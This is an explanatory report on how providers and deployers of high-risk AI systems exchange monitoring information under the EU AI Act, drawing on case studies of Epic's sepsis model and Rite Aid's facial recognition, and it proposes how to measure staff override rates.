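# Reporting between providers and deployers of high-risk AI: what each side cannot see and the minimum that should be reported

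## Providers, deployers and what each of them can see

Many organisations that use AI to make decisions about people did not build the system themselves. For example, an employer might buy software that ranks job applications, or a hospital might switch on a warning model that came with its patient-records software. The company that built the system knows how it works and how it performed in tests, while the organisation using it knows what happens when staff act on its output. Judging whether the system works well and treats people fairly takes both kinds of knowledge, and nobody has both unless the two organisations have arranged to report to each other.

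The terms *provider* and *deployer* come from the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. American writers usually call the provider a "developer" or "vendor". A deployer, such as an employer, hospital or benefits office, uses the system under its own authority. An *affected person* is someone about whom the system helps to make a decision, such as a job applicant or a patient. Affected persons usually have no contract with the provider and may never learn its name. The roles depend on what an organisation does with a particular system, so a bank that builds its own credit model and uses it is both provider and deployer.

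A *high-risk AI system* is one that the AI Act subjects to strict duties because of its use, for example in hiring, credit or medical devices. The same language model can therefore be part of a high-risk system when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

The provider gives deployers *instructions for use*, a document that explains how to operate and monitor the system. Once the system is in use, the provider continually collects and analyses data on how it performs, which is called *post-market monitoring*. This requires information from deployers, because most of the events worth monitoring happen on their premises.

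### One CV screener, thirty employers

In an invented example, a provider supplies a CV-screening system to 30 employers. Each month the system gives each employer 2,000 recommendations, 1,400 to reject the applicant and 600 to advance them. Recruiters override 84 of the 2,000, and four people complain.

The provider knows what data the model learned from, how it scored in tests, which version is running and who its 30 customers are. It does not know about the 84 overrides or the four complaints unless the employer reports them. The employer knows about both, and perhaps why its recruiters disagreed, but it cannot tell whether 84 is a lot, because the other 29 employers might each be overriding ten recommendations a month or four hundred. If all of them resembled the first, the system would produce 60,000 recommendations, 2,520 overrides and 120 complaints a month, and no one would see those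 totals.

| Information | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the model and its training data | Yes, apart from components it bought in | Only what the instructions for use contain |
| Test results | Yes | The summary the provider supplies |
| Updates and version changes | Yes | Only if the provider announces them |
| Who else uses the system | Yes | Rarely |
| How the system behaves at other deployers | Only if they report it | No |
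| Local inputs (CVs, patient records, camera images) | Only if it hosts the system and may look | Yes |
| Staff decisions, including overrides | Only if the deployer reports them or the software logs them | Yes, if staff record them |
| Complaints and appeals | Only if the deployer forwards them | Those that reach it |
| Outcomes of people accepted or treated | Rarely | Some |
| Outcomes of people turned away | No | No |
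| Harms that nobody reports | No | No |

Several entries in the provider's column depend on where the system runs. If the provider hosts it, all CVs pass through the provider's servers, but the contract and data protection law may still forbid the provider from studying them.

The two organisations cannot fill the last two rows by exchanging reports. An employer finds out how the people it hired turned out, but never how the applicants it rejected would have done. Similarly, an applicant who is refused a loan gets no chance to repay it. Neither side can directly measure how many applicants were wrongly rejected unless a few rejected applicants are advanced at random and their results tracked. Hospitals have less of this problem because a patient either develops sepsis or doesn't, whatever the model predicted, and the chart usually records which.

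People often have no way of knowing that an AI system played a part in a decision about them, as TRENDS Research & Advisory observes in *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Someone who doesn't know this is unlikely to complain about the system, so harms can go unreported and stay invisible.

### Three reasons the information stays where it is

Providers and deployers each lack access to information that the other holds. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) examines this problem in automated hiring, using a literature review and a reading of three laws. It reports that vendors design the algorithms but have little view of the settings in which employers use them. Employers choose and configure the product but cannot inspect the algorithm, and they often receive a high-level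 summary when they need detailed documentation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a paper about outside bodies that would check AI systems, observes that organisations across the economy need to evaluate AI tools where they use them but rarely have the developer's information to do so.

In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of them Google employees, describe monitoring after release in health care as a shared job in which developers track drift (the gradual change in a model's performance as its inputs change) and the adopting organisations watch whether clinical work stays safe. This division is sensible provided the two sets of findings are brought together, but the paper warns that data silos may limit monitoring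 across organisations.

A provider can also lack information about its own product. Many hiring tools are now built on a general-purpose language model that another company trained. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), the tool's provider remains legally responsible for showing that the tool conforms to the AI Act, but the documentation it can demand from the model's maker covers only high-level information about the model, its development and the origin of its data. The Act leaves any further disclosure to written agreement between the two companies. The "yes" entries in the provider's column therefore somewhat overstate what a provider can see.

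Other information is never recorded because nobody has a reason to collect it, so better access would not help. A recruiter who disagrees with a recommendation can simply choose a different option. Writing down why takes another minute and mainly benefits the provider and its other customers. TRENDS cites a 2025 industry survey in which fewer than half of organisations monitored the AI systems they had in use for accuracy, drift and misuse. Among small companies, the share was nine per cent. These figures are self-reported, so they are weak evidence of the exact level, but they probably overstate how much monitoring takes place.

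The last cause is that both sides have reasons to withhold information. A provider may fear exposing trade secrets, or losing sales if a weakness becomes known. A deployer that counts complaints and overrides creates records that a rejected applicant could use in a lawsuit. New York City's Local Law 144 is an example of a law that ignores these motives. It requires employers to commission an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools and publish a summary, but it places no duty on vendors. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that vendors can decline to take part in the audit on trade-secret grounds, and they cite research in which only five per cent of employers had posted the required reports. A separate analysis of 116 filed audits found missing demographic data and opaque methods.

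A remedy for one cause can be useless against another, so it helps to know which cause is at work. A data connection between employer and provider will not supply the reason for an override if no recruiter wrote it down. Even if recruiters had to record their reasons, the employer's legal department could still refuse to release them.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists commercial confidentiality among the reasons that the user of a system may not know its risks. It adds that a supplier may not know it has created a risk, or that the risk may arise only when technologies from several suppliers interact. Sharma and Molamohammadi give the example of a program that extracts data from CVs, which may show no bias by itself but still contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off score. Until the employer starts using that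 combination, nobody has information about the resulting discrimination that they could withhold.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospitals try to catch it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose patient-records software runs in more than half of American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's information sheet listed an area under the curve (AUC) between 0.76 and 0.83, which is the probability that the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

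*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on the records of one deployer, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The records covered 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. It still raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, 18 per cent of the total, and only 843 of these, about one in eight, involved sepsis.

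The two figures differ largely because they measure different things. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. A model built that way learns to predict the sepsis that doctors recognise, at about the time they recognise it. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the useful one for hospitals or patients. In a statement reported in Healthcare IT News's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that in real-time use the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom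 staff might otherwise have missed. That number comes from the study, which found that the model flagged 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7 per cent of all the sepsis cases.

In a later Michigan study, the model was no more accurate than a coin toss when researchers gave it only data from before a patient had received any treatment or test for sepsis (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). The model seems to have relied on signs in the data that doctors already suspected sepsis.

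One hospital system's result is weak evidence about other hospitals, so researchers examined more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. This spread matters more for reporting than the average does, and Epic's published range, which was based on three sites, could not have revealed it. The hospital at 0.54 had no way of knowing that another hospital was getting 0.72 from the same product. The data needed to find this out were already in hospital records, but it took a university hospital with research staff to analyze them.

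Epic revised the model. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, reported the company's statement that it began development in February 2021 and released the new version to customers in August 2022, with a definition of sepsis that matched the international consensus. The work began before the Michigan paper appeared, so the paper cannot fully explain the revision. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86. The original version's AUCs at the same systems ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

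This is a real improvement, but all four health systems had tuned version 2 to their own past patients before using it, so the figures do not cover hospitals that install it untuned. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, one site had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37, so the same score indicated quite different risks at different sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues also report, from Epic's figures for August 2025, that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used the original four years after the first study.

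Outside studies support some of the performance figures that vendors report but not others. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled 22 outside studies of Epic's models. The first sepsis model, which averaged 0.65, and two other models fell below the range Epic had reported. But Epic's index for identifying patients who are about to deteriorate scored 0.79, close to the company's figure of 0.80. A hospital that reads only the vendor's documentation cannot tell whether outside studies support the figures for the model it has bought.

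### Rite Aid's facial recognition

Epic's customers had the outcomes on file, but few people compared them with the predictions. Staff at Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, mostly did not record outcomes at all, according to a complaint that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, filed in December 2023. The account that follows also comes from that complaint. Rite Aid settled, and no court has tested the allegations.

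According to the FTC (2023), Rite Aid used facial recognition from two outside vendors between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The software compared everyone who entered a store with a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people, many of whose images were blurry. When it found a match, it sent an alert to employees' phones, most often with the instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. The software calculated a confidence score for each match, but the alerts generally left it out, so employees had to act on a match without knowing how likely it was to be correct.

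Information did not pass in either direction. Rite Aid did not ask its first vendor whether anyone had tested the product for accuracy, and signed a contract in which the vendor disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. It did not ask the second vendor for test results either. Rite Aid also did not find out for itself how accurate the products were. The first product had no function for recording the outcome of an alert, and Rite Aid set up no procedure of its own. The second product let employees "resolve" an alert, for instance by marking it a "Bad Match", and company policy required them to resolve every alert. Rite Aid did not enforce the policy, and between December 2019 and July 2020 employees left about two thirds of the alerts unresolved.

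Even so, employees recorded thousands of false matches in those months. The alert logs alone should have caused alarm. In one five-day period, a single watchlist image produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores. Another image, uploaded by a store in the Bronx, produced more than 1,000 alerts within about two months, nearly 5 per cent of all the system's alerts. Over 99 per cent of those 1,000 or more alerts came from in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 per cent of them, and although every recorded outcome was "Bad Match", the image stayed on the list.

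As a result, employees followed customers, searched them and accused them in front of their families. In one case, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. Low-confidence alerts were significantly more common in stores in areas where Black or Asian people formed the largest group. The share of all alerts that were false remains unknown because calculating it would require the missing two thirds.

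The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. According to the FTC's announcement, it also required the company to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, to notify people when such a system leads to action against them, and to investigate complaints and answer them in writing. Any future system would need a monitoring programme and proof of accuracy before use. Rite Aid was then in bankruptcy, so the order needed court approval. In a reply quoted in VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*, the company said the allegations concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores, whereas the FTC's announcement refers to hundreds. Rite Aid also said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier.

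Rite Aid had the alerts, the locations and a button for marking errors, and its vendors operated and supported the technology on its behalf, so lack of access was not the main obstacle. A provider that required a monthly count of alerts, resolved alerts and bad matches would have seen within a month or two that most of the data on resolved alerts was missing. Nobody appears to have had a reason to ask for this count, least of all a vendor whose contract placed the whole risk of error on the customer.

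### The accountability horizon

Academic work on this problem starts from the idea of "many hands". When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computer systems in 1996, with groups and organisations in mind. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argued in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that software now consists of services that separate companies run and that exchange data while the product is working. The many hands therefore belong to a chain of firms, some of which do not know that the others exist.

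Their central concept is the *accountability horizon*, the point in the chain beyond which a firm cannot see. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but it may know nothing past that. Even within the horizon its information is incomplete because, as the table above shows, whoever controls production does not know the uses, and whoever controls the use does not know the specification, training and testing.

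Cobbe and colleagues argue that assessing a risk requires knowing both how a system was made and where and on whom it is used, and that in many cases no firm knows enough about both. Laws that require each firm to manage its risks, including the AI Act, therefore demand something that many firms cannot do, and Cobbe and colleagues call this approach arguably inappropriate for such supply chains. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about new legal scholarship, noted that they are challenging the assumption in most proposals that some entity, whether creator, vendor or deployer, has the power to control the system and can answer for it.

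The information gap between providers and deployers does not close by itself, because each deployer depends on the provider far more than the provider depends on it. In the CV-screening example, each employer accounts for roughly a thirtieth of the provider's business, while the provider handles all of that employer's screening. An employer that wants the full test results has little bargaining power, and the provider usually writes the contract. The provider, in turn, has little to gain from pursuing any one employer for its override figures.

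This pessimism applies less to the provider of a CV screener. Cobbe and colleagues were writing mainly about general-purpose AI services that customers reach over the internet under standard terms, with few checks on who the customers are or what they intend. The provider of a CV screener sells one product for one purpose, to employers it knows by name and has signed contracts with. Provider and deployer are adjacent in the chain, well inside the horizon. Cobbe and colleagues object that measures for seeing further along the chain, such as identity checks on customers and technical monitoring of use, reach only one or two steps, but one step is enough for a provider and its deployers. The objection still applies to whatever lies further up the chain, including the language model inside the product.

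Sharma and Molamohammadi go further, arguing that no single actor could audit the whole of a hiring system with several vendors, even if everyone cooperated. Part of their evidence is that platforms such as LinkedIn or Indeed control applicant data that an audit would need and have no obligation to share it. This makes it seriously difficult for a provider and an employer to settle matters between themselves. But the claim covers only what one actor can see alone, so several actors might still establish a good deal by combining their records. Sharma and Molamohammadi assume they could, since they propose measures such as audits of the integrated system and continuous monitoring.

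*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of stakeholders in AI supply chains, notes that what happens downstream can feed back into upstream development, in loops that lack transparency and control. If the CV screener's provider retrains its model on recruiters' past decisions, a recruiter who approves bad recommendations without scrutiny helps train the next version to repeat them at all 30 employers.

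Most of this literature relies on conceptual argument and on readings of contracts and laws. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which tries to document relationships between firms, describes such empirical work as still relatively underdeveloped. Little is known about how much providers and deployers of high-risk systems already tell each other in private, and the best-documented cases are public failures.

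## Establishing what the law already requires to be reported

The AI Act requires providers to keep monitoring their high-risk systems after selling them. Deployers must also monitor the systems and tell the provider about certain problems. They must report grave harms at once, but the Act is vague about the everyday figures that might show a provider that something is going wrong. A deployer that never sent its provider a count of overrides or complaints would probably break no rule in the Act.

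The relevant duties are mainly in five articles of the AI Act: Article 12 on logging, 13 on instructions for use, 14 on human oversight, 26 on deployers and 72 on the provider's monitoring. The wording changed in places in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the old and new text. Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so courts have had no chance to interpret them.

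### Logs

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically for as long as it is in use. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's post-market monitoring, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system. For most systems, the article does not specify which events these are.

An override is an obvious event to log, but it often happens outside the system. A CV screener can log that it recommended rejecting an applicant, and when. If the recruiter then advances the applicant in a separate program or by phone, the screener cannot log the override. The provider could solve this by having recruiters enter their decisions in the screener, but Article 12 does not clearly require this.

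Only remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance (by their faces, for example), has a minimum list of what logs must contain. They must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The list does not include what those people concluded, so a log could meet the minimum without showing whether the match was wrong. Rite Aid's employees mostly failed to record this.

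The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control, normally for at least six months, but neither has to give them to the other. If an employer runs the screener on its own servers, the provider may never see the logs. Six months is also short, because an employer that reviews its figures once a year could lawfully have deleted half of that year's logs by then.

### Instructions for use and human oversight

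Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the system's purpose, its tested and expected accuracy, any known or foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. The instructions must also describe the human oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs.

Epic already gave its customers an accuracy figure, so the requirement to provide one would have changed little for them. The duty to describe circumstances that affect accuracy could have mattered more, since the sepsis model did much worse at some hospitals than at others, though a provider can only describe circumstances it knows about or can foresee.

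Article 13's list does not mention other deployers' experience with the system. If the CV screener's provider learns that override rates differ widely between employers, Article 13 does not clearly require it to tell any of them. Article 20 does require a provider to inform deployers when it takes corrective action because it has reason to think that a system breaks the Act. Article 13 also does not mention any information that deployers should send back to the provider.

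Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of the temptation to rely too much on its output, and "disregard, override or reverse" that output. The Act does not require anyone to count how often staff override the system. The system could satisfy this part of Article 14 even if recruiters had not rejected a single recommendation in a year.

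The Act covers complaints even less. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. These deployers are mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of credit-scoring and certain insurance systems. They must describe their arrangements for complaints in the assessment and report its results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. The article does not require them to report how many complaints they later receive or to send the assessment to the provider.

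### How Articles 26 and 72 refer to each other

Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system according to the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and monitor how the system operates. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using the system. It must also report serious incidents immediately, under rules connected with Article 73. For everything else, deployers must "where relevant, inform providers in accordance with Article 72".

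Article 72, however, places duties only on providers. A provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Under the article, this data "may be provided by deployers" or may come from other sources. "May" could give deployers permission or simply indicate where data might come from, but under either reading deployers do not have to send anything.

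An employer trying to find out what it must report to its provider therefore goes from Article 26 to Article 72, which contains no list. The provider's monitoring plan may contain one, but the employer can see the plan only if the provider shares it. The plan is part of the technical documentation, which is written for authorities and assessment bodies, and Article 13 does not require the provider to include the plan in the instructions.

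The provider's own duty is much firmer. It must keep checking that its system meets requirements that include effective human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. The provider of a CV screener probably couldn't check human oversight without some idea of how often recruiters disagree with the system. Override figures are therefore very likely to count as relevant data, and a provider that never asked for them would have difficulty defending its monitoring. But if a provider asked for them and 12 of its 30 customers ignored the request, it would have to look for other evidence, and none of the 12 would clearly have broken the law.

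The Act sets more definite duties elsewhere. Deployers that use biometric identification on recorded material must report on that use every year to the market surveillance and data protection authorities. The Act also requires a written agreement between a provider and its component suppliers, but it doesn't require one between a provider and a deployer.

### Can the provider create the duty in the instructions?

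A provider might try to close this gap through the instructions it writes, since deployers must follow them and Article 13 sets only their minimum contents. The CV screener's provider could tell employers to report each month how many recommendations their recruiters reviewed and how many they overrode. An employer that ignored this instruction would seem to be in breach of Article 26.

This argument is fairly strong when applied to counting overrides. Deployers must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions, so the instructions are the natural place to explain what to monitor. Article 14 also allows the provider to identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 13 requires the instructions to describe them. Counting overrides fits easily within both provisions.

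The argument is weaker for sending the numbers to the provider. The Act defines instructions for use as information about, in particular, the system's purpose and proper use, and emailing figures to a vendor is not obviously part of using a CV screener. Article 26 also separates informing the provider from monitoring. It requires deployers to inform the provider only "where relevant", and it refers to Article 72, not to the instructions. If the instructions alone could decide what deployers must report, that condition would have very little effect.

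This would also give providers a lot of power. A provider could oblige all its customers to hand over whatever data it liked by editing a document they never negotiated, and a public authority would enforce the demand. A court would probably want clearer wording before accepting that. Article 26 also protects the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures.

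The instructions can still influence what counts as relevant. If the provider states in them that an override rate above 15 per cent suggests the screener is misreading a certain type of CV, an employer that records 22 per cent could hardly argue that the provider had no need to know. The instructions therefore give a provider a reasonable claim to hear about unusual results, but a much weaker claim to routine reports when nothing unusual has happened. The provider needs the routine reports too, because it cannot tell what is unusual without them. A provider that wants them every month should put the duty in the contract and use the instructions to define what the employer must count.

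### Banks, police forces and machinery

Some deployers have lighter duties. A bank subject to EU rules on internal governance fulfils its monitoring duty under Article 26 by complying with those rules. A provider's monitoring instructions therefore have less force when such a bank uses a credit-scoring system. The exception mentions only monitoring, so it is unclear whether the bank must still inform the provider of what it finds.

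Articles 26 and 72 both exclude the *sensitive operational data* of police forces and other law enforcement authorities. The Act defines this as data that relates to preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes and could jeopardise criminal proceedings if disclosed. Details of a live investigation clearly qualify, but disclosing how many false matches a face-recognition system produced last quarter would rarely endanger a trial. In practice, the police force makes the initial decision about what is sensitive, and a provider that receives nothing cannot easily challenge it.

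AI in machinery is a newer exception. The July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the EU's machinery law to a part of the Act's first annex where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment lists the articles these requirements must reflect, including Articles 72 and 73 but not Article 26. A machine's manufacturer will therefore have to monitor it in use, while the factory that runs it may have no matching duty under these rules to inform the manufacturer.

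Supervision can also be divided between authorities. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and a hiring tool built on it, the Commission's AI Office supervises the company, while a national authority supervises the employers that use the tool. If the employers' reports were not reaching the company, neither authority could find out why on its own.

### What changed in July 2026

The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on whether a system falls under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, or Annex I, which lists laws on products such as medical devices.

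| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | General start date of the Act, which the amendment left unchanged |
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on combining the Act with product-safety laws |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance on the monitoring plan, with a template |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for Annex I products |
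| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The change to the monitoring plan may matter more for reporting than the delay does. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template by February 2026, with a list of what every plan must contain. That list would have been the natural place to require override or complaint figures. The Commission will now publish guidance with an optional template instead. The European Union justified this in the preamble as giving providers the flexibility to adapt monitoring to their own organisation. This argument has some merit, since monitoring a sepsis model requires different figures from monitoring a CV screener, but deployers can no longer expect the law to supply a standard form.

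The guidance is also due only three months before the Annex III duties begin. In that time, the CV screener's provider would have to read it, revise its plan and agree changes with 30 employers. A provider that wants reports from the first day will have to decide what to ask for before the guidance appears.

A more helpful change extends the guidelines that the Commission already had to publish on the requirements for high-risk systems, which must now also cover deployers' duties under Article 26. They could explain when informing the provider is "relevant" and how much reporting the provider's instructions can require. The amendment sets no deadline for this addition, although its preamble urges the Commission to have supporting measures ready in due time.

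### Systems already in use

Article 111 exempts the provider and deployers of a high-risk system from the Act if the system was on the market before the postponed duties begin, unless its design later changes significantly. According to the preamble of the amending law, the exemption covers the whole type and model once a single unit has lawfully gone on sale. A CV screener first sold in November 2027 could therefore be sold to new employers in 2029 without any of the high-risk duties, as long as its design had not changed significantly.

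AI products change often, so it matters which changes count as significant. The preamble to the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a *substantial modification*, meaning a change that the provider had not planned in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Routine retraining might not qualify, but a rebuilt model with a new definition of what it predicts, like Epic's second sepsis model, probably would. Under a rule like Article 111, the Act would then cover the new version but not the old one, which many organisations kept using and which needs monitoring more.

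Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives a separate deadline of 31 December 2030 for AI in certain large EU information systems. A private employer with an old, unchanged screener has no such deadline, so if it or its provider wants reporting, they will have to agree on it themselves.

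### Do Articles 72 and 73 already apply?

The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26. The duties to monitor systems and report serious incidents are in Articles 72 and 73, which belong to Chapter IX, so on a literal reading they have applied since the general start date of 2 August 2026.

Some commentators read the law this way. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, records Articles 72 and 73 as applying since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in many Annex I products, including medical devices. It describes the amendment as bringing these providers' duties forward. Under the original Act, the obligations for these products were to start in August 2027. The amendment replaced that date with one that covers only parts of Chapter III,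 so the general date of 2 August 2026 applied to Articles 72 and 73 instead. *Article 73*, on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the same start date for incident reporting.

The Commission's position is harder to determine. Before the amendment, the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for the incident rules. Its current *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes the amendment into account, lists enforcement as starting on 2 August 2026 for general-purpose models, prohibited practices, transparency and AI literacy. It mentions neither post-market monitoring nor incident reporting. The omission suggests that the Commission does not regard them as enforceable yet, but a short timeline is weak evidence on a point of law.

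There are two reasons in the text to doubt the literal reading. First, Articles 72 and 73 apply to high-risk systems, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. Second, systems on sale today will already be on the market when the postponed duties begin. Under Article 111, the Act will apply to them only if their design changes significantly after that date, or if they are intended for public authorities, which have until 2030 to comply. On this view, Articles 72 and 73 are formally in force but apply to almost no systems.

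The second view seems more persuasive, though a provider that relies on it takes some risk. A medical device manufacturer already has monitoring duties under device law, so it would lose little by acting as if Article 72 applied. Even if the literal reading is right, providers would have to collect data from deployers that have no duty under the Act to supply it before December 2027, since Article 26 is undoubtedly postponed until then.

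### Guidance and standards available now

Providers and deployers have little official material to work from. The guidance on serious incidents was due in August 2025, and the Commission published a draft that September. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still describes both this guidance and the guidelines on which systems are high-risk as drafts in an overview that includes the July 2026 changes. Neither subject includes the routine exchange of override or complaint figures.

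Technical standards could fill in some of the detail. A provider that follows a *harmonised standard*, one officially recognised by the EU, can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, they have published one such standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, and are still developing the rest. This standard is the closest to reporting, because Article 17 makes post-market monitoring and communication with customers part of quality management. But it applies only to providers, so it cannot oblige an employer to send anything.

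### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado's 2024 AI law also separated developers from deployers, and in one respect it went further than the EU. As enacted, it required a developer that learned its system had probably caused discrimination to inform the state attorney general and all known deployers within 90 days, so other employers using the system could have learned of a problem that one of them found. A credible report from a deployer was one of the events that started the 90 days, but the law required the deployer to notify the attorney general, not the developer. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, and anyone with business in Colorado should check the current text before relying on the 2024 version.

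South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, places duties on companies that develop "high-impact" AI and on companies that use it to offer products or services. High-impact AI includes AI used in hiring and loan decisions. Both kinds of company must manage risks, explain results as far as is technically possible, protect users, provide human supervision and keep records. An employer that only uses a finished screening product for its own recruitment appears to count as a user, so it would not have these duties. The Act has no general requirement for such an employer to tell the developer how often its recruiters overrule the product or how many applicants complain.

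## Measuring and reporting how often staff overrule the system

An employer that wants to tell its provider how often staff override the system can start with a short formula, since the AI Act supplies none:

> Override rate = recommendations that staff overrode ÷ recommendations that staff reviewed in the same period

In the CV-screening example, 84 overrides in 2,000 recommendations give an override rate of 4.2 per cent. The formula leaves several choices open, and a provider cannot compare the override rates of two employers that chose differently.

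### What counts as a review and as an override

Recruiters may approve recommendations without reading them. Suppose they open only 1,200 of the 2,000 applications and confirm the other 800 recommendations in bulk. Their 84 overrides are 4.2 per cent of all recommendations but 7 per cent of those they read. Only the 1,200 should count as reviewed. The provider also needs to know about the 800, because no recruiter could have caught an error among them. The employer should report the numbers of overrides, reviewed recommendations and bulk confirmations instead of a percentage.

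Dates can also distort the override rate, since a recruiter may decide in April on a recommendation the system made in March. If the employer dates both reviews and overrides by the recruiter's decision, each override is counted in the same month as its review, and the figures exclude applications still awaiting a decision.

Staff sometimes change the system's output only partially, such as when a recruiter moves an applicant from 40th place in a ranking to 12th. A workable rule is to count a change as an override if it alters what happens to the affected person. The move to 12th place would count if the employer interviews the top 20 applicants, but not if it interviews the top ten. A bare score, such as a risk score of 13 out of 20, doesn't recommend anything, so staff cannot override it unless the instructions for use specify what they should normally do at that score.

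Staff can also avoid a recommendation without overriding it. If a recruiter changes an applicant's years of experience from two to five, the screener may switch from "reject" to "advance", and the log will then show that the recruiter agreed with the screener. The change may be an honest correction or a way of getting the desired answer. SAMA's *5.3 Overrides* (2006), a rule on credit ratings from Saudi Arabia's central bank, required banks to monitor cases in which staff excluded variables or altered inputs, as well as cases in which they overrode the rating.

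The employer should also report overrides in each direction separately. In the example, recruiters advanced 70 of the 1,400 applicants whom the system would have rejected (5 per cent) and rejected 14 of the 600 whom it would have advanced (2.3 per cent). Lenders have a name for each kind of override. The Open Risk Manual defines a *high-side override* as refusing a customer whom the system would accept. *Model Management Best Practices*, a guide from the credit-scoring company FICO, defines a *low-side override* as approving an account that scored below the cut-off.

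There are two practical reasons to report the two directions separately. First, the combined rate can change even if recruiters behave the same way. If the system recommended 1,000 rejections and 1,000 advances next month, and recruiters overrode the same share of each as before, the combined rate would fall from 4.2 to 3.7 per cent. Second, the employer can later check only the overrides that advanced someone, because it has no outcomes for rejected applicants.

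### Where the measure comes from

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7, covered the statistical models that US banks use for lending and other decisions. The OCC (2011), another bank regulator, issued the same guidance and told banks to examine why staff overrode a model and to track how the overridden cases turned out. The reasoning was that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved results, would often mean that the model needed revision.

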